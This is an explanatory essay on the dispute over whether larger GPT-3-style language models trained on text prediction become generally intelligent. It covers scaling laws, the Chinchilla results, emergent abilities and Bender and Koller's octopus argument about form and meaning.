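# Can Larger Language Models Outgrow the Limits of Text Prediction? The Dispute over GPT-3's Successors

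## GPT-3 and the claims made for its successors

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in May 2020, was the largest announced at the time. It wrote essays, translated, answered questions and did some arithmetic, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text and had changed little from the previous model except the scale. Some people argued that a larger system of the same kind, trained on more text, would become generally intelligent, meaning able to handle most intellectual tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones, without special preparation for each. Others held that GPT-3 was an advanced form of the predictive text on a phone, and that more data would make it more fluent without enabling it to analyse material or form ideas from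 understanding. A third group saw text prediction as a foundation that needed something added to it.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the sequence is "She filled the kettle to make a cup of". A model might give "tea" a probability of 0.60, "coffee" 0.25 and "cocoa" 0.05, and spread the remaining 0.10 over everything else in the vocabulary. (The numbers are invented.)

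During training, the software uses these probabilities to compute a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. If that token was "tea", the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. For "coffee" it is 1.39, and for "cocoa" 3.00. A probability of 1 for the right token would give a penalty of zero. The average penalty over a body of text is the model's loss, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Researchers call this first and largest stage of training pretraining. Developers can use so much text because the right answer is always the next token, so nobody has to label the data.

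The loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how it does so. For a common phrase, it would nearly be enough to count which words have followed it before. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a "deflationary" view on which language models do roughly this at enormous scale, as if tallying how often "dog" or "cat" comes after "The best pet is a". But counting fails when the exact sequence has never occurred before. Over many sentences like "48 plus 76 is", a model that can add will have a lower loss than one that has stored only the sums in its training text. Whether training actually produces a method of adding or a collection of shortcuts is an empirical question. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the training objective tells us little about which it produces, and much of the dispute over "mere prediction" depends on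 this point.

To produce an essay, the software runs the model in a loop. It picks one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the lengthened text back in to get probabilities for the next token. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that whoever runs the system separately chooses how tokens are picked. The software can always take the likeliest token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws at random, the kettle sentence will end in "coffee" about one time in four, and the rest of the passage will follow from that word. At GPT-3's average of about 0.7 words per token, a 700-word essay takes around a thousand rounds. The loop has no separate step for making an outline or checking a fact, so any planning would have to happen inside the calculation that yields each next token.

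### What OpenAI built

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and English Wikipedia. GPT-2, from the year before, had nearly the same design but only 1.5 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of size, the team also trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Loss fell smoothly as the models grew and closely followed the curve predicted by earlier work on such regularities, known as scaling laws.

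GPT-3's surprising ability was what Brown and colleagues called few-shot learning, which means doing a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, the text that the model is to continue. Until then, language models had usually needed further training on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples to do well on a particular task. Brown and colleagues instead put typically 10 to 100 examples in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. Given "bread: pain, cheese: fromage, apple:", a model that predicts well should continue with "pomme". According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2.

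Some of the test tasks were odd enough that the training text was unlikely to contain them. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string with stray symbols between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved about 8 per cent of these when given only an instruction and about 67 per cent when given examples, which suggests that it learned the task from the prompt. It could not reverse the letters of a word. Brown and colleagues left open how often GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples and how often it recognises one from training. They thought that the answer probably varied by task, with word puzzles more likely to be learned from the prompt and translation more likely to be learned in training.

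GPT-3 could do arithmetic, but unreliably. The researchers tested it on 2,000 random problems of each type, with examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct.

| Largest number allowed | Possible pairs of numbers | GPT-3's correct additions |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10 thousand | 100% |
| 999 | 1 million | 80.2% |
| 9,999 | 100 million | 25–26% |
| 99,999 | 10 billion | 9–10% |

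A model of this size could perhaps have memorised every two-digit sum, but memory is a poor explanation of the three-digit score. When the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions, they found 17. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they may have missed some. Yet GPT-3's score fell from 80 per cent on three-digit additions to 10 per cent on five-digit ones, which would not happen to a person who had mastered carrying. Its wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation, but it could equally be a sign that the model had only part of the rule. The comparison with the next model down, at 13 billion parameters, encouraged people to extrapolate. That model got two-digit additions right only half the time and longer ones less than a tenth of the time.

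The same paper warns that scaling up any model of this type might eventually run into "the limits of the pretraining objective", and might be doing so already. The objective weights every token equally, so in the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin", the word "to" counts as much as the name of the drug. Useful assistants may also need to take actions towards a goal rather than just predict. A model trained on text alone has no experience of video or physical interaction, and therefore lacks a great deal of context about the world. Finally, GPT-3 had needed far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Brown and colleagues expected that pure prediction would probably need "augmentation with a different approach", and named learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning and images as promising candidates. OpenAI's own researchers were thus closer to the third position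 than to the view that size alone is enough.

### The reception in 2020

OpenAI began to give selected outsiders access to GPT-3 in July 2020, and the samples they shared spread quickly. "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future," wrote the developer Arram Sabeti. *MIT Technology Review* quoted him in "OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless", which compared the model to a vast scrapbook of snippets glued together from the internet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the hype "way too much".

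*Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a symposium of that summer, collected nine short responses by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. The philosopher David Chalmers took the more hopeful side. In his view, GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence" because one system could do so many things. It could converse, write small programs, play chess and Go in a limited way, and do a reasonable job on letter puzzles for which a colleague had once spent years writing a dedicated program. He granted that the training was mindless analysis of the statistics of language, but argued that doing this really well takes some of the capacities of general intelligence. He was more interested in the direction of progress than in GPT-3 itself, and asked what GPT-4 and its successors might bring after such a large step from GPT-2. He also expected limits in principle, for example in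 perception and action, and thought human-level AI was probably still decades away.

Others expected larger models to keep improving. The essayist Gwern Branwen had expected returns to diminish before a model reached GPT-3's size, but wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that "the scaling curves still are not bending". Branwen thought models with trillions of parameters were feasible and worth building, and attributed some of GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic to the way its tokens split numbers, a design flaw that later versions could fix. Experts at a discussion reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from more parameters and data, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

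One reply to these claims was that GPT-3 was still predictive text. Henry Shevlin, another of the philosophers in the symposium, observed that it was in the most abstract sense not so different from the text predictors that phones had carried for decades, though he found that talking to it felt "radically different" from using GPT-2. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti's 2020 article, quoted in *Imitating Imitation*, called reading GPT-3 as the beginning of general AI "merely uninformed science fiction". Shannon Vallor predicted in the symposium that GPT-3's "next, more powerful version" would fail to be intelligent in the same ways. She argued that understanding is a labour that an agent keeps up over time, whereas GPT-3 starts afresh with each text. Her example was an essay on machine consciousness in which the model reversed its position every few sentences.

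Both sides argued from samples that made the model look better than it was. *GPT-3* (Dale, 2020), a survey of the year's coverage, pointed out that people commonly ran a prompt several times and published the best result. The Guardian's editors assembled an essay from the best parts of eight outputs and printed it under a headline that credited a robot with the entire article. OpenAI's controlled test of fluency is better evidence. When about 80 Americans tried to tell real news articles of some 200 words from generated ones, they were right 76 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 52 per cent for GPT-3, which is close to chance. The test shows how well GPT-3 could write short news items, but not whether it understood them.

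### Three meanings of "understanding"

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word to mean at least three things. One question that Brown and colleagues found GPT-3 bad at illustrates the differences: "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?"

Understanding can mean performing well on new cases. By this definition, a system understands melting if it answers correctly about the cheese, candle wax on a radiator, and other combinations it has never seen. Written tests can measure this if they contain no unintended clues. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human scores on a test of which statement fits an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test to remove this clue, BERT did no better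 than guessing.

Understanding can also mean having an internal model of the subject, something inside the system that represents temperature and melting points and that the system uses to work out the answer. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had this in mind when he wrote that the superior understanding of people and animals may come from "internal models of how the world works" (quoted in *Beyond World Models*, 2025). Beckmann and Queloz likewise start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. Finding out whether a language model understands in this sense requires examining its internal workings as well as its answers.

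The third meaning is grounding, a connection between words and the things outside language that they are about. Exam scores are not direct evidence of it. Someone who has eaten cheese and burnt a finger on it knows from experience what the question is about, and it is not obvious that any amount of text could supply the same knowledge. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", which a person understands by mapping the word to a sensation, "not to another word".

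A pocket calculator can do sums that nobody has ever typed into it, though it has no connection to anything the numbers might count. Much of the dispute over GPT-3 comes from confusing what a model can do with whether it understands or has any connection to the world. In *The understanding debate*, a later reply to Chalmers, Roitblat argues that these models "do just one thing", which is to compute the probability of tokens given other tokens, and that readers supply most of the meaning. But he allows that a sufficiently large model can solve any task that can be posed as predicting a sequence, so better test scores could not refute him. Vallor's position is easier to test. She holds that intelligence breaks down where understanding is missing, which implies that the failures should persist in more powerful versions. A sceptic who argues that a model will fail at some written task because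 it has no body also needs to show that the task cannot be done without grounding.

A 2022 survey, reported by Mitchell and Krakauer, asked 480 researchers in natural-language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of these, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. The question did not define that sense, so the two groups may have disagreed about the models or only about the meaning of "understand". Chalmers anticipated this problem in 2020, when he suspected that GPT-3 and its successors would force people to "fragment and re-engineer" their concepts of understanding.

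### How today's systems differ

The language models in use at the end of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size. After pretraining, developers train them further to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer, and to solve problems by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. Many of them take in images and sound as well as text. The software around them lets them search, run programs and use other tools, and feeds the results back into the prompt. Reasoning models also write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, whereas GPT-3 had to answer arithmetic problems directly. Keller and Eisenmann credit the most recent advances to such further training as well as to larger models and datasets. Each call to the model still predicts the next token, as Lin notes, but the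 systems now include every addition that the GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", listed as promising. Their successes are therefore weak evidence about what a larger GPT-3, trained on text prediction alone, could have done.

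## The case that larger models trained on more text become generally intelligent

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple networks become generally intelligent when their size, training data and computing power grow enough. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen distinguishes a strong form from a weak one. According to the strong form, researchers with a network design that keeps improving as it grows need only train larger versions, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. According to the weak form, which Branwen attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of the mind, and scale helps only after they have found these algorithms. Those who expected a larger GPT-3 to become generally intelligent held the strong form.

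The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) outlined the argument most clearly, but rejected its conclusion, in *larger language models may disappoint you*. The first claim is that more computing power and data will keep lowering the loss, possibly until only the true randomness of text remains. The second is that a model that had learned every other pattern would have a large share of all human abilities, because the text includes advanced mathematics textbooks, translations between many languages and debates among leading economists. The last claim, and the only one nostalgebraist rejected, is that these abilities will appear at a scale people can afford.

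### Scaling laws

Much of the confidence in larger models came from a regularity in the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out of the count the parameters that encode the vocabulary. When data was plentiful, the loss L closely followed a formula in which N is the number of parameters:

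L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Similar laws held for the amount of training text and for compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The shape of the network, such as its number of layers, hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends flattening, though they noted that they must flatten eventually because text is never entirely predictable.

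The improvement is regular but slow. The exponent for compute is 0.050, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and little on more text. GPT-3 fitted this advice, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. The old advice for ten times the compute was to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text, whereas the new advice was to multiply both by about 3.2. Part of the disagreement came from the training schedule. Training software makes smaller and smaller adjustments as a run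 nears its end. Kaplan's team had estimated the results of short runs from results partway through long ones, before the adjustments had shrunk, which distorted the comparison between size and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The middle term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The last term is the loss that comes from limited training text. To test their advice, the team built Chinchilla, a model with fewer than half of GPT-3's parameters and more than four times its training text. The formula gives these predictions for the two:

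| | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 175 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Constant | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.94 |

Compared with GPT-3, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.022, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.088. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would only reach 1.94, the same as Chinchilla. The comparison somewhat favours Chinchilla, since its training took nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3's. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, is a fairer comparison because its compute budget was about the same as Chinchilla's. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. In practice, Chinchilla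 outperformed both of the larger models on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

After this result, "scaling up" meant adding training text as well as parameters. In 2020 people had talked mainly about trillions of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated in one estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should have 26.5 trillion tokens of text, nearly 90 times what GPT-3 had. It is unclear whether that much good text exists.

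The constant, 1.69, is the formula's estimate of the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Even that predictor could not always be sure whether the next word would be "tea" or "coffee". A model would have a loss of 1.69 if it always gave the right token a probability of 18 per cent, and a loss of 1.94 if it always gave it about 14 per cent. Nobody has measured this minimum loss. The estimate comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, and it changes when the fit changes.

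Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed how easily it moves. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the same kind of formula again. Their constants were different:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants made the errors worse. With the new constants, the predicted loss is 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap is about half as wide, and Chinchilla is closer to the floor than it had seemed. The refit supports the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the team had done with Chinchilla, whereas the original formula had implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025)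 also found that the advice held up. However, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's predictions get worse the further a model's compute is from that of the models used for the fit.

### Why lower loss should require skill

Branwen argues that word statistics account for only the early fall in loss. If they accounted for all of it, the fall would be of little interest. The essay measures loss in bits per character, which is the same kind of penalty, calculated with base-2 logarithms and averaged over characters instead of tokens. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words, such as "Washington" appearing near "Jefferson", brings it below 3. At around 2 bits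 the model's sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines.

After that, each kind of error is harder to remove, and removing it improves prediction less. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets the pronoun right. Remembering which characters in a story are dead, or that ice cream does not melt in a freezer, improves prediction far less. Branwen says "the last bits are deepest" because a model that has used up the easy regularities can improve only by getting such things right.

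The same pressure might lead a network to learn how to add instead of memorising sums. Branwen guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would occupy. Memorising therefore takes less space at first, and for two-digit sums it might always do so. But a stored table grows with every new sum in the training text, while a procedure stays the same size. With enough examples, the table takes more space than the procedure, and the simplest thing that fits the data, in Branwen's words, "just is arithmetic".

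This argument assumes that training will find the solution that needs fewer resources, and that the text contains enough sums for the difference to matter. GPT-3 did well on three-digit sums and poorly on five-digit ones, which is consistent with a model partway to learning addition. Researchers have since found circuits that carry out addition inside trained networks, so the outcome Branwen described is at least possible.

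Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, makes the case with the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and a reader has to have followed the clues to predict the name. In the 2023 Stanford eCorner lecture *Inside OpenAI*, Sutskever added that if artificial neurons are not so different from biological ones, then what a large network does when it predicts words very well may be "not that different from what people do when they speak".

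In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) reproduces part of a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry, with one symbol missing. Anyone used to mathematical writing can tell that the symbol must stand for a point, but only a reader who understands the geometry and the previous page can be almost certain which point. Williamson concludes that if a system is very good at predicting the next token, "it necessarily has some sort of understanding".

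The conclusion is reasonable if "understanding" means getting new cases right, and perhaps also if it means having an internal model of the subject. It has no bearing on grounding. The argument also requires the novel and the proof to be new to the model, because a model trained on reviews of the novel, or on another copy of the textbook, can fill the gap from memory. Finally, the argument claims only that very good prediction would require understanding, and training may never produce prediction that good.

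Following a proof lowers a model's loss very little. Suppose the missing symbol could stand for any of five points. A model that gives each point equal probability has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on that token, while a model that is certain of the right one has a loss of zero. Averaged over a page of 1,000 tokens, the difference is 0.0016 per token, about a fortieth of the predicted difference between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen argues that a model will memorise an enormous number of facts before it starts to learn reasoning, because facts lower the loss a great deal and reasoning helps only "once in a great while".

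Branwen also needs to estimate how low the loss must go, and takes human performance as the target. By Branwen's figures, people can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and a model that matched them could do any writing job. Branwen estimates GPT-3's loss at 1.73 per token, or about 2.5 bits. Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in similar text, which puts GPT-3 at roughly 0.6 bits per character. GPT-3 was therefore already below the human figure when it could not reliably add five-digit numbers. The comparison is rough, since the texts were different. Still, a model can evidently offset worse predictions on hard tokens with better ones on spelling, names and stock phrases, so matching people's average loss does not guarantee matching their abilities. The model would also have to predict the hard passages as well as people do.

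In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever disputed the worry that a system trained to predict human writing could at best equal the people who wrote it. He argued that if the network is smart enough, one can ask it what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if nobody quite like that contributed to the training text. This requires the network to extrapolate beyond its examples, which sceptics doubt it can do.

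### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

Kaplan and colleagues called for research on whether lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and suggested that a smooth curve might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Two years later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

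The scaling side's best case is Word in Context, a test in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected its design, which reads only from left to right, or the training objective itself. But PaLM, a Google model that also read from left to right, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. Scale had overcome what looked like a limit of the method. OpenAI's prompt may have contributed to GPT-3's failure, since nostalgebraist considered it severely suboptimal. Wei and colleagues later called the tasks that models still failed "prime candidates for future emergence". They have a point that a current failure doesn't prove a limit, but the same reasoning lets supporters of scaling blame any failure on insufficient scale.

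Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation: many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.8^5 of the time, or 33 per cent. At 95 per cent per token, it gets 77 per cent of answers right. A modest improvement in the model has more than doubled its score. With longer answers the effect is extreme:

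| Accuracy per token | Five-token answers fully correct | 100-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | almost none |
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for addition and found that larger models produced steadily more accurate sequences of digits, Quanta Magazine reported. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks where small models' scores stayed flat, the probability the models assigned to the right answer was still improving.

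The scoring rule does not explain every jump, and a partial-credit score can mislead too. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. Schaeffer and colleagues' measure compares answers digit by digit, so it rates 22 and 11 as equally close to 21, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A smooth curve on such a measure may not show progress in learning to add.

Other experiments found abrupt changes even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU during training. This probability began to rise only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained addition models that differed only in their random starting values and scored each by its worst token, which is also a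 continuous measure. The scores still formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer sums and one of models that had not, with few in between. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

The scoring rule also matters less to someone who needs the work done, because a computer program with one wrong token may not run. In a reply to nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous researcher janus used the arithmetic for 100-token answers to reach the opposite conclusion. If a task takes many correct steps in a row, a small, smooth gain on each step can turn a useless model into a useful one. nostalgebraist had not considered this and thought it might explain GPT-3's sudden success at arithmetic, but pointed out that the jump happens only while accuracy per step is moving through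 the right range. Applying the argument still requires knowing where in that range a task lies.

### Which abilities arrive, and when

nostalgebraist's main objection was about speed. Suppose a model really would become generally intelligent if its loss reached the floor. Most of the abilities that matter might still lie in the last sliver above it, in a difference so small that researchers could hardly measure it. The smooth loss curve would continue as predicted, and for any affordable model nothing interesting would happen. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas cannot exclude this, because they predict an average over all tokens and give no list of skills.

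Enthusiasts answered that it had already happened, since GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist was not convinced, and thought larger models mainly made existing skills more reliable. On this view, the few-shot scores that seemed to show new skills mixed up whether a model can do a task with whether it can tell from the prompt which task to do. The examples in a translation prompt, for instance, must mostly show the model that the user wants a translation. janus tried three prompts asking the same GPT-3 model to sort lists of five numbers. It succeeded 28 per cent of the time with a plain description, 50 per cent with ten examples and 76 per cent when the request looked like programming documentation. After further training on each task, BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks on which OpenAI compared them, so either GPT-3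 was much more capable than its scores showed, or most of its extra size had added very little to its abilities.

GPT-3 cut GPT-2's loss by about a quarter, not by half, as Branwen wrote when asking what another large cut would bring. Branwen compared a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2, measured in bits, with 1.73 for GPT-3, measured with natural logarithms. In GPT-3's units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3. If GPT-3's new abilities were real, they came with a smaller fall in loss than Branwen supposed. This helps the case for scaling a little, because smaller falls take less compute.

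Supporters made some attempt to forecast abilities as well as loss. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plotted the scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions against their loss, in 11 categories of task. Most categories improved at similar rates and roughly in a straight line, so average performance looked predictable. The exceptions included arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which the smaller models made no progress and the larger ones improved very quickly, so extending the line from the smaller models would have missed the improvement. The paper also warned that such forecasts become much less reliable the further they go, and that models often solve a benchmark by exploiting hidden regularities in it.

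That second problem remains. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that scaling laws originally described how accurately models predict text, and that researchers use benchmarks to connect this accuracy to claims about ability. But benchmark questions leak into training data, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score drastically. Kearns still accepts the central argument for scaling. Internet text records people arguing, calculating and recalling history, so a model that predicts it better also gets better at modelling what those activities produce.

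Branwen argued for scaling on the grounds that loss had kept falling, abilities had kept appearing, and those who predicted a halt had been wrong. The scaling side never claimed to have a timetable. Branwen's essay includes a short dialogue on what scaled-up models would learn, in which the answer is "I don't know", and nobody else appears to know either. The record is a good reason to expect further gains from the next model, but a much weaker reason to expect general intelligence from text prediction at any particular size, and nostalgebraist's objection to that second expectation stands.

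### The hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

Defenders of scaling now usually mean something broader than a bigger GPT-3. Branwen's 2020 essay already imagined a system 100 times larger, trained on 100 times the data, including video and images, at the core of an agent that learned and planned across thousands of tasks. In October 2025 Branwen added a note to the question of whether this would happen: "Roughly, yes." The 2022 follow-up, which declares that "the curves have not bent", also has notes from 2025 assessing its predictions. Branwen thinks language models have borne the essay out by continuing to gain from better ways of using them. The prediction that the largest vision models would become robust to deliberately misleading images remains unproven, and the prediction that large companies would be too nervous to release powerful models to the public was wrong.

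Sutskever has moved further. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) gives his rough chronology of research from 2012 to 2020, scaling from 2020 to 2025, and research again from 2026. He still expects very capable AI and founded the company Safe Superintelligence to build it. But he now looks to new ideas for what he once expected from scale, which brings him close to the weak form of the hypothesis.

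Williamson, speaking to mathematicians in July 2026, defended both the scaling laws and the claim that good prediction requires understanding. But he described a model that has only been pretrained as "a strange beast", prone to producing insults, lies or gibberish about as often as they appear on the internet. He credits later training, including reinforcement learning, with turning it into a system that can write working code and sometimes correct mathematics.

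## The case that text prediction is not understanding

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI described GPT-3, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on text alone cannot produce understanding, however large the model. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), discusses slightly older models such as BERT and GPT-2, but if its argument is sound, it applies equally to GPT-3 and any successor trained the same way. Sutskever and Williamson argue instead that a system that predicts text very well must in some sense understand it.

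### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller call the observable part of language, such as letters on a page, speech sounds or bytes in a file, its form. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the speaker's communicative intent, the purpose for which the speaker used it. If someone in a draughty room says "It's cold in here" to get a companion to close the window, e is the sentence and i is the request about the window. Understanding the sentence means recovering i from e. Expressions also have a standing meaning, which stays the same across uses and also connects them to things outside language.

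Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and things outside language.
2. The training text of a language model contains expressions and nothing else.
3. No learner can work out a relation from examples of only one side of it.
4. Therefore a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

A reader who knows no Hungarian could spend years studying a Hungarian phrase book with the English column torn out. They could learn which words go together and which phrases resemble each other, and still not know which phrase to use to ask for the bill.

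### The octopus

Bender and Koller make the same point with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which cannot visit or see the islands, taps the cable and listens. It knows no English but is excellent at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies to A accurately. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and guesses that they are partly interchangeable. But it has never seen a coconut, so it could not pick one out from a row of objects.

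The lonely octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because much of it serves a social purpose and hardly depends on particular facts. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus cannot build anything, because it does not know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for. It bases its reply on how B used to answer similarly worded messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but in Bender and Koller's view only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning.

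Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus gives useless advice because it has seen no similar exchange and does not know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller write that A would then discover the deception, if A survived the bear.

The emergency tests both whether the octopus can connect the word "stick" with actual sticks and whether it has any information about fighting bears, and it has neither. If the cable had carried fifty years of hunting magazines, the octopus could have told A to wave the sticks overhead, shout and back away slowly. A might then have lived, though the octopus would still not recognise a bear. The real B has handled plenty of sticks and may have no idea what to do about a bear. Much of the failure in the story therefore comes from missing information, and the internet has a good deal of information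 about bears. The story is much better evidence that the octopus lacks grounding than that it must give bad advice.

### Why more text would not help

Bender and Koller expected the objection that models have an enormous amount of text to learn from. They replied that the amount is irrelevant, because however long the octopus listens, it receives only more expressions and never the things they are about. On this view, a scaling law measures progress in learning form, and extending the curve would not show that a model had learned meaning.

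If knowing what bears are helps to predict what B would say about them, then training that lowers the loss will push a model towards whatever substitute for that knowledge the text can provide. If it doesn't help, the lack of that knowledge will never show in anything the model writes. Bender and Koller's octopus eventually gives itself away, so they accept, at least in part, that the missing meaning affects prediction, which makes their argument testable.

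A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the 2020 paper gave correctly completing "Three plus five equals" as an example of something beyond "any pure LM", meaning a language model trained on text alone. GPT-3 could already do harder sums than that.

The reason for the mistake lies in step 2, and Bender and Koller came close to identifying it themselves. In another thought experiment, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what the programs do when run, and must then work out the result of running one. They considered this impossible, but acknowledged that some code comes with unit tests, which specify what the code should return for a given input. A learner that used these tests would have partial grounding as well as form, though they thought a human developer would have to equip it to interpret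 them.

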